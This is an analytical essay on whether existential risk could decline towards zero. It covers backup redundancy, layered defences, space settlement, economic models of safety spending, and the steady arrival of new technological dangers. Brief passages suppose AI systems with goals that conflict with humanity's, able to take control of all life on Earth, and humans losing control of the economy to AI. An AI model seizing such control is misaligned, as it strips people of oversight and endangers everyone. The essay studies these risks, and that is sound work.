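Rausand describes a checklist for choosing beta in the international safety standard IEC 61508. An engineer answers about forty yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The resulting beta is between 0.5% and 5% for units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. Backups of these kinds can therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 200. If one planet faced a one-in-six risk per century, and separate planets were as independent as the best-separated industrial equipment, any number of planets would still face a risk of about 1 in 1,200 per century. There is no good reason to expect planets to resemble signal processors,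 and the true figure could be much better or much worse. But the formula m^N assumes a beta of zero, which would surprise an engineer.

Rausand makes clear that the beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that a cause disables either one component or all of them, so it will exaggerate the risk of total loss if many shared causes spare a few components. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, with the odd result that reducing common-cause failures increases independent ones in the model. Good data are scarce even in industry because common-cause failures are rare.

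Rausand distinguishes between a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Dispersing people to other planets changes the location, but the settlers would still have the same biology and, at least at first, probably much the same software and scientific knowledge.

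Failures with a shared cause can happen at different times. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air in a room makes every gas detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart. If somebody checks the detectors often enough, the first failure is a warning. Similarly, a shared weakness that destroys settlements one at a time over several centuries is much less dangerous than one that destroys them all in the same month, provided that people in the remaining settlements find out why the first one failed.

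In a cascading failure, the loss of one component overloads the next, and so on. One of the definitions Rausand quotes excludes cascades from common-cause failure. But a colony that depended on Earth for medicines and spare parts would die in a cascade, some time after Earth did. Until it can do without those supplies, it isn't a second copy in the sense that m^N requires.

### Layers of defence

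Failure probabilities can also multiply across safeguards of different kinds. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence against a disaster that could kill everyone. Prevention keeps it from starting. Response keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience lets enough people survive to recover, even if most of humanity has died. The probability of extinction from a given danger is the product of its chances of getting past each layer, given that it got past the earlier ones. If each chance is 10%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%.

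Halving any of the three factors halves the product. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times, and conclude that a large enough budget should be split among all three. But one layer of defence may be useless against a particular danger. A big asteroid, for example, does its damage everywhere almost immediately, so money spent on responding to it would be better spent on deflecting it or securing food supplies.

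However, there are only three layers, and we can't keep adding more as we can with hard drives. The product of their failure rates may be small, but it stays constant unless at least one layer keeps improving. If we halved one layer's failure rate each century and the others got no worse, the risk would fall exponentially. That would require endless improvements, and according to the same paper, each layer offers diminishing returns.

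The multiplication is valid even if the layers tend to fail together, because the second and third probabilities already take into account that the earlier layers have failed. The mistake is to estimate each layer's failure rate from its ordinary performance and then multiply. Suppose that in nine centuries out of ten the world is well governed and each layer fails 5% of the time, while in the tenth it is badly governed and each layer fails 50% of the time. On average, each layer fails 9.5% of the time, and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.09% per century. The true average is about 1.3%, fifteen times higher, and 99% of it comes from the badly governed centuries. Multiplying averages also understates the risk for settlements if all of them are safe in some centuries and all are fragile in others.

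Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions of this kind risk factors. A regional war might never threaten humanity directly but could make countries less able to cooperate against something that does. Growing specialisation and global interdependence might gradually weaken resilience without any conspicuous event. One catastrophe may also disable the defences against the next. Their smaller example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to this one that it could no longer keep taxiing and departing aircraft on separate routes.

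They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers, which can work in either direction. Travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow its spread but also slow research on a treatment. The restrictions might also happen to protect some people from a deliberate attacker. This is a large gap for anyone who wants a numerical estimate, because the product depends heavily on how the layers affect one another.

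Their account of how a disaster could reach everyone is more useful for judging backups. In a ubiquity risk, the danger is present everywhere that people could be, like the radiation from a nearby gamma-ray burst or a toxin throughout the atmosphere. In a vector risk, people carry the danger with them, as they could in a pandemic with a long incubation period. In an agency risk, somebody is trying to reach everyone. They set aside, as too unlikely, a disaster that has none of these properties but reaches everyone by chance. With people scattered all over the planet, m^N, the chance of losing every group to separate accidents, is already negligible.

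Each kind of danger calls for a different kind of separation. Distance protects people from a ubiquity risk if they are outside the affected region. Protection from a vector risk depends on isolation, so a sealed bunker on Earth may work as well as a base on Mars. Neither distance nor isolation is reliable against an enemy who knows about the refuges and plans accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are continuously occupied. They also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that extra shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

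### Settling other planets

Settlements in space are the most ambitious form of backup. Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring". The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that colonising space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term, and Elon Musk gives survival as one of the main reasons for settling Mars. On this view, planets with their own land, governments and values would back one another up like Eubanks's hard drives, and only an improbable run of separate disasters would destroy them all.

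David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts that settlements would provide good protection against natural disasters, since asteroids and supervolcanoes are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole, so removing all of the natural risk would reduce the total by less than a thousandth of its value. Settlements might also help with climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only 1 in 1,000. Most of Ord's one in six comes from dangers such as engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence with goals that conflict with humanity's, and Thorstad doubts that Mars would be out of their reach. He finds it hard to believe that a machine able to take control of all life on Earth would then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars.

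The objection seems stronger for AI than for pathogens. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, and a settlement there would presumably depend on computers for its air. The voyage takes more than half a year with present rockets, which is longer than the incubation period of most known infections, so an accidental epidemic from Earth might well end on the ship before it arrived. But Thorstad's example is an agency risk as well as a vector risk, because it involves a group of scientists who set out to kill everyone and could send the pathogen deliberately.

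How much settlements help therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from dangers that would destroy Earth and every settlement together. Suppose again that Earth faces a one-in-six (16.7%) risk per century. If half of that risk comes from such dangers, even an unlimited number of settlements would only reduce it to 8.3%. If nine tenths does, they would only reduce it to 15%. Either one-time reduction would be valuable, but the risk could fall exponentially only if the share from these common dangers kept shrinking century after century.

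Interstellar distances might keep settlements from failing together. Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light years may have years to prepare before a catastrophe in one system reaches another. News of the danger travels at the speed of light, so the slower the danger moves, the more warning there is. From a star 4.2 light years away, a ship at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive about 38 years after the news. At 99% of the speed of light, it would arrive roughly two weeks after. A danger that spreads by radio, such as hostile software or an appealing but fatal idea, would arrive together with the news, so distance protects against it much less well than against germs or warships.

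Over very long times, the cosmic expansion that limits the number of copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's model would also carry some copies so far apart that not even information could ever pass between them again. After that, no new event in one region could harm copies in the other. They might still fail in the same way if they already shared a flaw when they separated.

Thorstad grants that interstellar settlement could protect very distant descendants, but replies that it is many millennia away, too late to make the time of perils short. The strength of this reply depends on the current risk. Suppose it takes 5,000 years to establish independent settlements around other stars. Humanity's chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 9,000 if the risk stays at Ord's figure of one in six per century, and 61% if it stays at 1%. Someone who thinks the present danger is fairly low can therefore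 reasonably hope that the distance between settlements will eventually push the risk towards zero. But if Ord's figure is right, something else has to reduce the risk first, and settlement might then no longer be the main reason for the decline.

Settlement might also add dangers. Thorstad notes that the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Torres, among others, have argued that expanding into space would increase existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who also cite both writers, suggest that settlements on other planets could protect against what are now ubiquity risks, but leave open whether colonising space would be desirable overall. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups may also become a tempting target for terrorists. In all these cases, the shared risk c could rise with the number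 of copies, N.

In an invented example, each settlement has an independent 10% chance of perishing over a century, and each pair of settlements has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills everyone. The total risk is about 1% with two settlements, 0.13% with three and 0.07% with four, which is the minimum. Adding more settlements then raises the risk, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of settlements. The risk is 0.1% with five, about 0.45% with ten and above 11% with fifty, which is worse than the 10% risk with only one.

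The same reversal can happen without wars between settlements. Extra settlements protect humanity when all of them have to fail before it dies out, but they add to the risk if a single group anywhere can destroy everybody. If each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this per century, a hundred groups produce a combined risk of 9.5% per century, and a thousand groups produce a 63% risk.

Both examples assume weapons that can reach everyone. That is conceivable within the solar system but much harder between stars, where a war between two neighbouring systems might leave thousands of others untouched. Having many separate settlements protects humanity well against local disasters of this kind. Deudney and Torres's worry is therefore most pressing in the early period, when there are only a few settlements and they are close enough for the weapons of one to reach the others easily. Humanity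 would have to pass through that period to reach the safer one.

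## Would a richer society spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero?

As people get richer, they tend to pay more to avoid dying, because a third car adds little to their lives while another year of life is worth more to them than before. If whole societies behave in the same way, they might create dangers as their economies grow and later spend enough to remove them. Economists have built models of this in which the hazard rate rises and then falls exponentially, even if nobody cares much about the distant future. The models depend on a few numbers, and the most important ones are hard to measure.

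### Aschenbrenner's first model

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the 2019 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* alone, before Philip Trammell became a co-author. The economy in this version makes two kinds of goods. Consumption goods make life pleasant but bring some danger with them. Safety goods, which include pollution controls, laboratory protection and arms treaties, reduce the danger. The hazard rate is

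hazard = d × C^p / H^q

where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and d, p and q are constants. The model uses totals, not amounts per person, because the danger of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons there are and not on how many people share them.

If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, both kinds of output grow at the same rate. The hazard then falls exponentially if q is larger than p, and grows exponentially if p is larger. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, p is 0.4 and q is 0.3, so each doubling of the economy raises the hazard by about 7%. Aschenbrenner thinks p is probably larger, since technological dangers seem to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on containing them rose from almost nothing.

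A planner who can change the shares of workers and scientists in safety does better. Aschenbrenner's planner is selfish and impatient, but still moves workers, and later scientists, into safety as people get richer. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, the hazard rises at first but eventually declines exponentially, following an upside-down U that economists call a Kuznets curve.

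But if p is too much larger than q, the hazard keeps growing even when nearly everyone works on safety. The limit depends on how productive research is. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range in which each 1% of population growth eventually raises output per person by between 0.5% and 2%. Catastrophe is certain if p is more than 1.5 times q at the low end of that range, or more than three times q at the high end. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible", especially as recent studies find sharply diminishing returns to research, but sets it aside because no policy could make a difference in such a world. Setting it aside is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it gives no reason to expect that the hazard will fall.

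### Why the value of extra consumption matters

In their draft of December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the two kinds of goods with a simpler trade-off. Technology determines the most that people could consume, A, which grows at a constant rate. People keep a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

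hazard = d × A^a × x^b

Since a is positive, better technology is always more dangerous if people keep the same share. This concedes a lot to pessimists about technology.

The model also requires b to be larger than a. If people freeze their consumption at today's level and put all further growth into safety, x halves each time technology doubles, so the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(a−b). If a is 1 and b is 2, the hazard halves. If b were smaller than a, the hazard would rise even with all growth going into safety, and people could stop the rise only by consuming less and less forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as destroying civilisation by other means and rule it out by assumption, although Aschenbrenner had earlier found this hopeless case surprisingly possible.

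The outcome depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption C, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ). Doubling consumption therefore halves that value if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

A planner who gives up 1% of consumption loses an amount proportional to C^(1−γ), because 1% of a larger consumption is more dollars, each of them worth less. In return, the hazard falls by about b%. The value of this is proportional to b × hazard × V, where V is the value of civilisation's future. At first the loss is greater than the gain, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep the two equal:

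C^(1−γ) = b × hazard × V

If γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, however rich people become, so V has a ceiling too. The left-hand side shrinks as consumption grows, so the hazard must also shrink. At a γ of 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially.

If γ is exactly 1, V grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls as 1/t. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the left-hand side and the hazard settles at a constant. Catastrophe is certain in both cases. Suppose γ is 0.5, a is 1, b is 2, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. The hazard then settles at 0.5% a year, and from that point civilisation lasts 200 years on average. People in this example make ever larger sacrifices for safety, but they still value extra consumption too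 much to give up enough to keep the hazard falling.

The planner's discount rate doesn't affect which of these outcomes occurs. A lower discount rate reduces the hazard, but with γ above 1 the hazard eventually declines exponentially at any discount rate. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require governments to care about people a million years from now.

The evidence on γ mostly favours the argument. Economists estimate it from evidence such as how people invest and work, and usually get a figure above 1. But the argument depends on γ staying above 1 for societies hundreds of times richer than ours, and nobody has observed choices at that level of wealth. With γ at 1.5 and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other assumptions, a year of life today already has two thirds of the value of the best possible year. If future technology could make life many times better, extra consumption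 would lose its value more slowly than a γ of 1.5 implies, and the hazard might never fall far enough.

### How fast the hazard would fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5, a at 1, b at 2, and growth and discounting both at 2% a year. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match an often-cited but unmeasured figure from the Stern Review on climate change. In the simulation, the hazard rises for about 25 years, peaks just under 0.2% a year and then declines. The probability of long-run survival, starting from today, is about 65%.

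The eventual rate of decline is

(b − a) × (γ − 1) / (b + γ − 1) × growth rate

which comes to 0.4% a year. The hazard then takes about 170 years to halve, and falls by about a third each century. Because the decline is so slow, less than a tenth of the cumulative hazard from today onwards comes before the peak. A generation that saw the risk start to fall would still have most of the danger ahead of it.

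Other values of b and γ give very different results. The table keeps a at 1 and growth at 2% a year. For easy comparison, the last column assumes that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and falls at its eventual rate from now on.

| b | γ | Eventual decline per year | Time to halve | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.0% | 69 years | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67% | 104 years | 86% |
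| 2 | 1.5 | 0.40% | 173 years | 78% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.10% | 728 years | 35% |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.06% | 1,109 years | 20% |

The hazard falls exponentially in every row, but in the last two rows humanity probably doesn't survive. For survival to be likely, γ has to be well above 1 and b well above a.

The decline also requires large sacrifices. Two centuries after the peak in the simulation, people consume less than a tenth of what they could. That is still more than four times what they consumed at the peak, so they are giving up wealth they have never had, which may be easier than giving up something familiar. The sacrifice can also include lost profit as well as spending, as when a society decides not to build a profitable but dangerous machine it knows how to build. Even so, it is hard to think of any society that has given up nine tenths of its potential income for safety.

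In the simulation, nobody makes any sacrifice for safety until the hazard peaks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge is unappealing. Real societies already spend something on safety while the danger is arguably still growing. Their paper shows that a slightly different formula, in which the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, removes this problem. Spending then rises gradually from the start, and the hazard follows a smoother curve with the same eventual rate of decline.

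### How much risk does safety effort remove?

If b is 2, people have to cut the share they still keep by 29% each time they halve the hazard at a given level of technology. Safety effort per unit of consumption therefore has to grow exponentially.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a more favourable case, based on redundancy. Each unit of consumption has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and each unit of safety effort applied to it multiplies that chance by a fixed fraction. If each safeguard stops half of the disasters that reach it, ten safeguards let through only about one in a thousand. Safety effort per unit of consumption then only has to grow linearly for the chance to fall exponentially. With the other numbers from the original simulation, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year, halving every 69 years instead of every 173. Consumption eventually grows at close to 2%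 a year, the same rate as technology, instead of 0.8%.

This version assumes that safeguards fail independently, which is probably too optimistic if they share designers, software and inspectors. The power-law formula with b = 2 may underestimate how well safeguards work when they really are independent.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, roughly estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted safety spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would remove at least 5.4% of the risk for about 0.064% of world consumption, which implies that b is at least 87 at today's level of spending. If b were that high at every level of spending, the hazard in the simulation would eventually fall by almost 1% a year, and the planner would already be spending heavily on safety instead of waiting another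 25 years.

However, the estimate covers the first measures a society would take, which are presumably the cheapest. The eventual rate of decline depends on the measures still available after people have given up most of their potential consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the estimate can't show whether b stays the same throughout. It is good evidence that more safety spending would be worthwhile now, but very weak evidence about the risk several centuries from now.

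### Stagnation, slow growth and pauses

If technology stops advancing in this model, the planner chooses a level of safety once and has no reason to change it. The hazard then stays constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

Growth can also be too slow. If technology grows as t^k, long-run survival is possible only if k is greater than

(b + γ − 1) / ((b − a) × (γ − 1))

which is 5 in the simulation. (The draft prints a − b where it should have b − a. As printed, the threshold would be negative, so any growth at all would be enough.)

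A threshold of 5 is hard to reach. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. If that number stopped growing, technology would grow as a power of time. If doubling the number of researchers also doubled the rate of discovery, k would then be only between 0.5 and 2, based on the range that Aschenbrenner cites for the productivity of research. Catastrophe would be certain unless something else, such as AI systems that do research, kept the total research effort growing. This problem doesn't arise in the 2024 model because exponential growth at a constant rate is assumed rather than explained.

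The model also gives a reason to advance technology faster, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains in terms of Aschenbrenner's earlier work. People face some risk every year until they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so reaching that point sooner may be worth a higher annual risk in the meantime. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the probability of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology for ten years at today's hazard would lower it by about the same amount. Both effects are small compared with the 35% chance of catastrophe that remains either way.

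If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain with or without growth, but faster growth can bring it sooner. In the earlier example with γ at 0.5, growth leads to a hazard of 0.5% a year and an average remaining lifetime of 200 years. Stagnation with a hazard of 0.1% a year would give about 1,000 years.

In these models "technology" includes vaccines, disease monitoring and everything else that makes people safer. A general halt would stop work on all of them, unlike a pause in one dangerous field. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, and that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than either. The value of a narrower pause depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates how much hazard a pause in AI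 development would prevent per month, and that amount varies with the share of effort that goes into safety during the pause.

### When inventing is the dangerous part

So far the danger has come from having a technology, which makes it a state risk. If the danger comes from introducing technologies, like drawing unknown balls from Bostrom's urn, then stagnation is safe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model of this kind in 2016 and compared it to Russian roulette. Each advance brings prosperity but might kill everyone, and society has to decide whether to risk another.

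In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's restatement of Jones's model, each doubling of technology carries the same risk, whether it takes ten years or a hundred. If γ is above 1, society should eventually stop. The extra consumption from another pull becomes less and less valuable, while people have a better and better life to lose. The best level of consumption at which to stop is

((r + γ − 1) / r)^(1/(γ−1))

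where r is the cumulative hazard from multiplying technology by e (about 2.7), and a consumption of 1 makes life barely worth living. If γ is 1.5 and r is 0.1, each doubling carries about a 7% risk of catastrophe and society should stop at 36. On the scale that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, consumption today is about 9. Society would therefore double its technology twice more, at a 13% risk of killing everyone, and then stop for good.

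Rising wealth makes people more cautious in both models. In the roulette model, the risk falls to zero because people give up on progress, but in the state-risk model, giving up on progress makes catastrophe certain. Whether it is safer to stop or continue depends on how much of the danger comes from having technologies and how much from inventing them, and nobody has measured either.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise the roulette model by making the hazard proportional to the speed of technological development raised to a power z. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each stage and multiplies the hazard by 2^z, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(z−1). Speed therefore doesn't affect the total risk if z is 1, as in Jones's model, but doubling the speed doubles the total risk if z is 2.

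If the planner is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief speed-up reduces the total risk as long as z is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), rather than below 1. This threshold is 5 with the simulation's values of b and γ. It is higher because the planner responds to faster development with stricter safety measures. The result assumes that the same effort can protect against several dangerous experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage and that other plausible models would probably give different results.

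In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus instead on which rate of technological growth minimises total risk. They conclude that this rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth raises consumption without adding to total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes a passage from the new version about transition risk. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

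This is more cautious than the 2024 abstract, which said that faster development typically reduces the risk. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that risk "is outrun". That doesn't follow, because the safest growth rate could be above zero but below the present one.

### Does anyone act like the planner?

According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but doesn't accept it. He objects that Aschenbrenner's early model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, growing richer and consuming more cautiously might do little to reduce them.

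Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. Technology does raise the hazard directly in the newer model, so the reply has some force. But x is just C/A, so the same formula can also be written as

hazard = d × C^b / A^(b−a)

In the model, better technology makes people safer at any fixed level of consumption, and they can always reduce the hazard further by giving up some consumption. This may be reasonable for dangers that come from using a technology on a large scale, and a weapon design harms nobody until somebody builds the weapon. The formula is less suited to dangers that are cheap to create. If a few people with inexpensive equipment could make a pathogen that kills everyone, the rest of society could give up most of its income without stopping them, unless it found something effective to spend the money on. That possibility corresponds to a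 low value of b, which the model excludes by assumption.

The other difficulty is that the model assumes a single planner for the whole world, and actual spending is very different from what that planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the total is much higher when it includes regulation and measures that serve several purposes.

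Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Most of Jones's scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. One per cent of world consumption would be about 7,000 times Ord's figure. So selfish people who believed the risk estimates would already have good reason to pay for far more safety than they seem to be getting.

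Part of the explanation may be that safety is a public good. A country that pays to reduce the risk of extinction bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Suppose that ten equal blocs share the world in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that the hazard depends on their average restraint, and that each bloc counts only the benefit to its own people. Each bloc stops making sacrifices when the hazard is still ten times what a single planner would accept at the same level of consumption. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.9% a year, about a century from now instead of in 25 years. The probability of long-run survival falls from 65% to about 10%, or to about 50% if there are only two blocs.

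In this example, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year whether there is one planner, two blocs or ten. Selfishness makes the hazard higher throughout but doesn't change how fast it eventually falls. The hazard can therefore fall exponentially even under very bad policy, but the chance of extinction can still be high.

Pessimism has a similar effect. The planner protects the future because it is valuable, and it is less valuable if it is likely to be destroyed anyway. If people in the simulation wrongly came to believe that they faced an extra, unpreventable 2% risk of extinction every year, they would discount the future at twice the rate. They would then spend less on the dangers they could reduce, which would make the hazard about 74% higher in the long run. A high hazard that people could reduce also makes the future less valuable, but this effect is small when the hazard is 0.1%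 a year.

Rivalry could do more damage than either selfishness or pessimism. Each of the ten blocs merely ignores how its safety spending benefits the others, and it loses nothing by being more careful than they are. In an arms race, a careful country or company may fall behind, so fear of its rivals may keep it spending on dangerous technology however rich it becomes. Greater wealth would then fund the arms race as well as safety.

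*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Commitment devices, limits on resources and mergers between firms can sometimes improve the outcome, so it depends on institutions as well as wealth.

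Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting, as an arms race would be if it continued for as long as there were rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which restates their hazard formulas, adds the condition that no obstacle, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from shifting their efforts towards safety. It applies those formulas only to an economy in which humans are still in charge. If people lost control of the economy to AI systems, their growing willingness to pay for safety would no longer determine how much safety there was.

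## Do new technologies bring new dangers as fast as old ones are solved?

The growth models treat technology as a single quantity, but real dangers arrive one by one. Nobody could have died in a nuclear war in 1930 or from an engineered virus in 1960, and the list of possible causes of extinction will presumably be different in 2100. Even if people got steadily better at handling every danger on the list, the total risk might not fall if the list kept growing.

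### Every danger declines but the total doesn't

Suppose that one new danger arrives every century. It starts with a hazard of 2% per century, and people halve it in each later century with treaties, vaccines or whatever else works. The first century has a single danger at 2%. The second has a new one at 2% and an old one at 1%, which makes 3%. The total is 3.5% in the third century and 3.75% in the fourth, and it approaches

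2% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 4%

and stays there for good. Humanity would last roughly 25 centuries on average. A historian of any one danger in this world would find a perfect exponential decline, and might easily expect the total to decline in the same way.

If each danger starts at a hazard of a and falls to b times its previous value each century, the total hazard settles at a/(1 − b). Solving dangers faster reduces the total, but never below a. If people removed nine tenths of each danger every century instead of half, the total would settle at 2.2%. If they eliminated each danger after its first century, it would still be 2%.

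Each danger in the original example adds a total of 4% to the cumulative hazard, twice its starting level. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if the starting hazards of all the dangers that ever arrive have a finite sum. The sum is finite if dangers stop arriving, or if new ones become milder or rarer quickly enough. The table shows the chance of survival for several patterns of arrival. Each danger's hazard halves every century in all rows except the second.

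| New dangers | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per century at 2% | 70% | 2% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| The same, but each disappears after one century | 82% | 14% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| One per century at 2% for ten centuries, then none | 70% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| One per century, each starting a tenth lower than the last | 78% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
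| One per century, the nth starting at 2%/n | 89% | 81% | 68% | 51% | 0 |

In the fourth row, the total hazard rises to 3% in the third century before it starts to fall. Although each danger halves every century, the total's rate of decline approaches only 10% per century, because each century's new danger is only 10% smaller than the last. Rarer arrivals can have the same effect as milder ones. If the chance of a new 2% danger is 100% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century, ten dangers arrive on average, and the chance of lasting forever is again 67%.

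Total risk can fall exponentially only if the risk added by new dangers also falls exponentially, so the rate at which people solve known dangers matters less.

### Reasons to expect more dangers

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

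Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged colleagues to keep quiet, but others would have made the same discovery. Governments could never have collected all the glass, even if they had banned it. Eventually somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for money, or out of curiosity.

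Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

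The hypothesis is a weaker argument for endless risk than it may seem. In Bostrom's main definition, "devastation" starts at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from either. The hypothesis also requires only one black ball. If there were exactly one, humanity would face a single terrible transition and then no more of that kind. The urn is a reason to expect at least one more serious danger, but not one every century forever.

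Bostrom's argument casts doubt on the assumption that people will halve each danger once it exists. He says that a vulnerability closes when affordable protection becomes available, or when people lose the ability to exploit it. But some technologies may have no such protection, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one of them. If so, and if people keep the knowledge, only politics can reduce the danger. If politics can't eliminate it, one old invention may be enough to create a risk floor.

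John Sotos, a physician, has tried to put numbers on what happens when a lethal technology spreads. The model of Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, has two parameters. E is the number of people, groups or states that could end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that civilisation is still going after y years is

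C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

Sotos guessed at E for biotechnology by searching PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The papers listed more than 1.5 million authors' names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Most of these people could not build a weapon that ends civilisation, and perhaps nobody yet knows how. Sotos uses the count to suggest how many people might be able to build one if somebody discovered a method.

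If a million people had the means and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it, the median lifetime would be about 700 years and the risk would be 9.5% per century. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years by Sotos's formula for growth. With a million capable people, a risk of one in a million per century would require each person's annual chance to be 1 in 100 trillion. It's hard to imagine any education system or background check achieving that, so most of the reduction would have to come from making the weapon harder to obtain or less effective.

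Sotos argues that threats can come one after another, each needing its own defence, so developing one defence long before the 700 years were up would not end the danger. If living things are vulnerable to a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, a civilisation is exposed for a million years. Besides inventing each defence, people have to detect the attack, decide in time to respond, manufacture the remedy (perhaps in billions of doses) and distribute it before the disease has spread too far.

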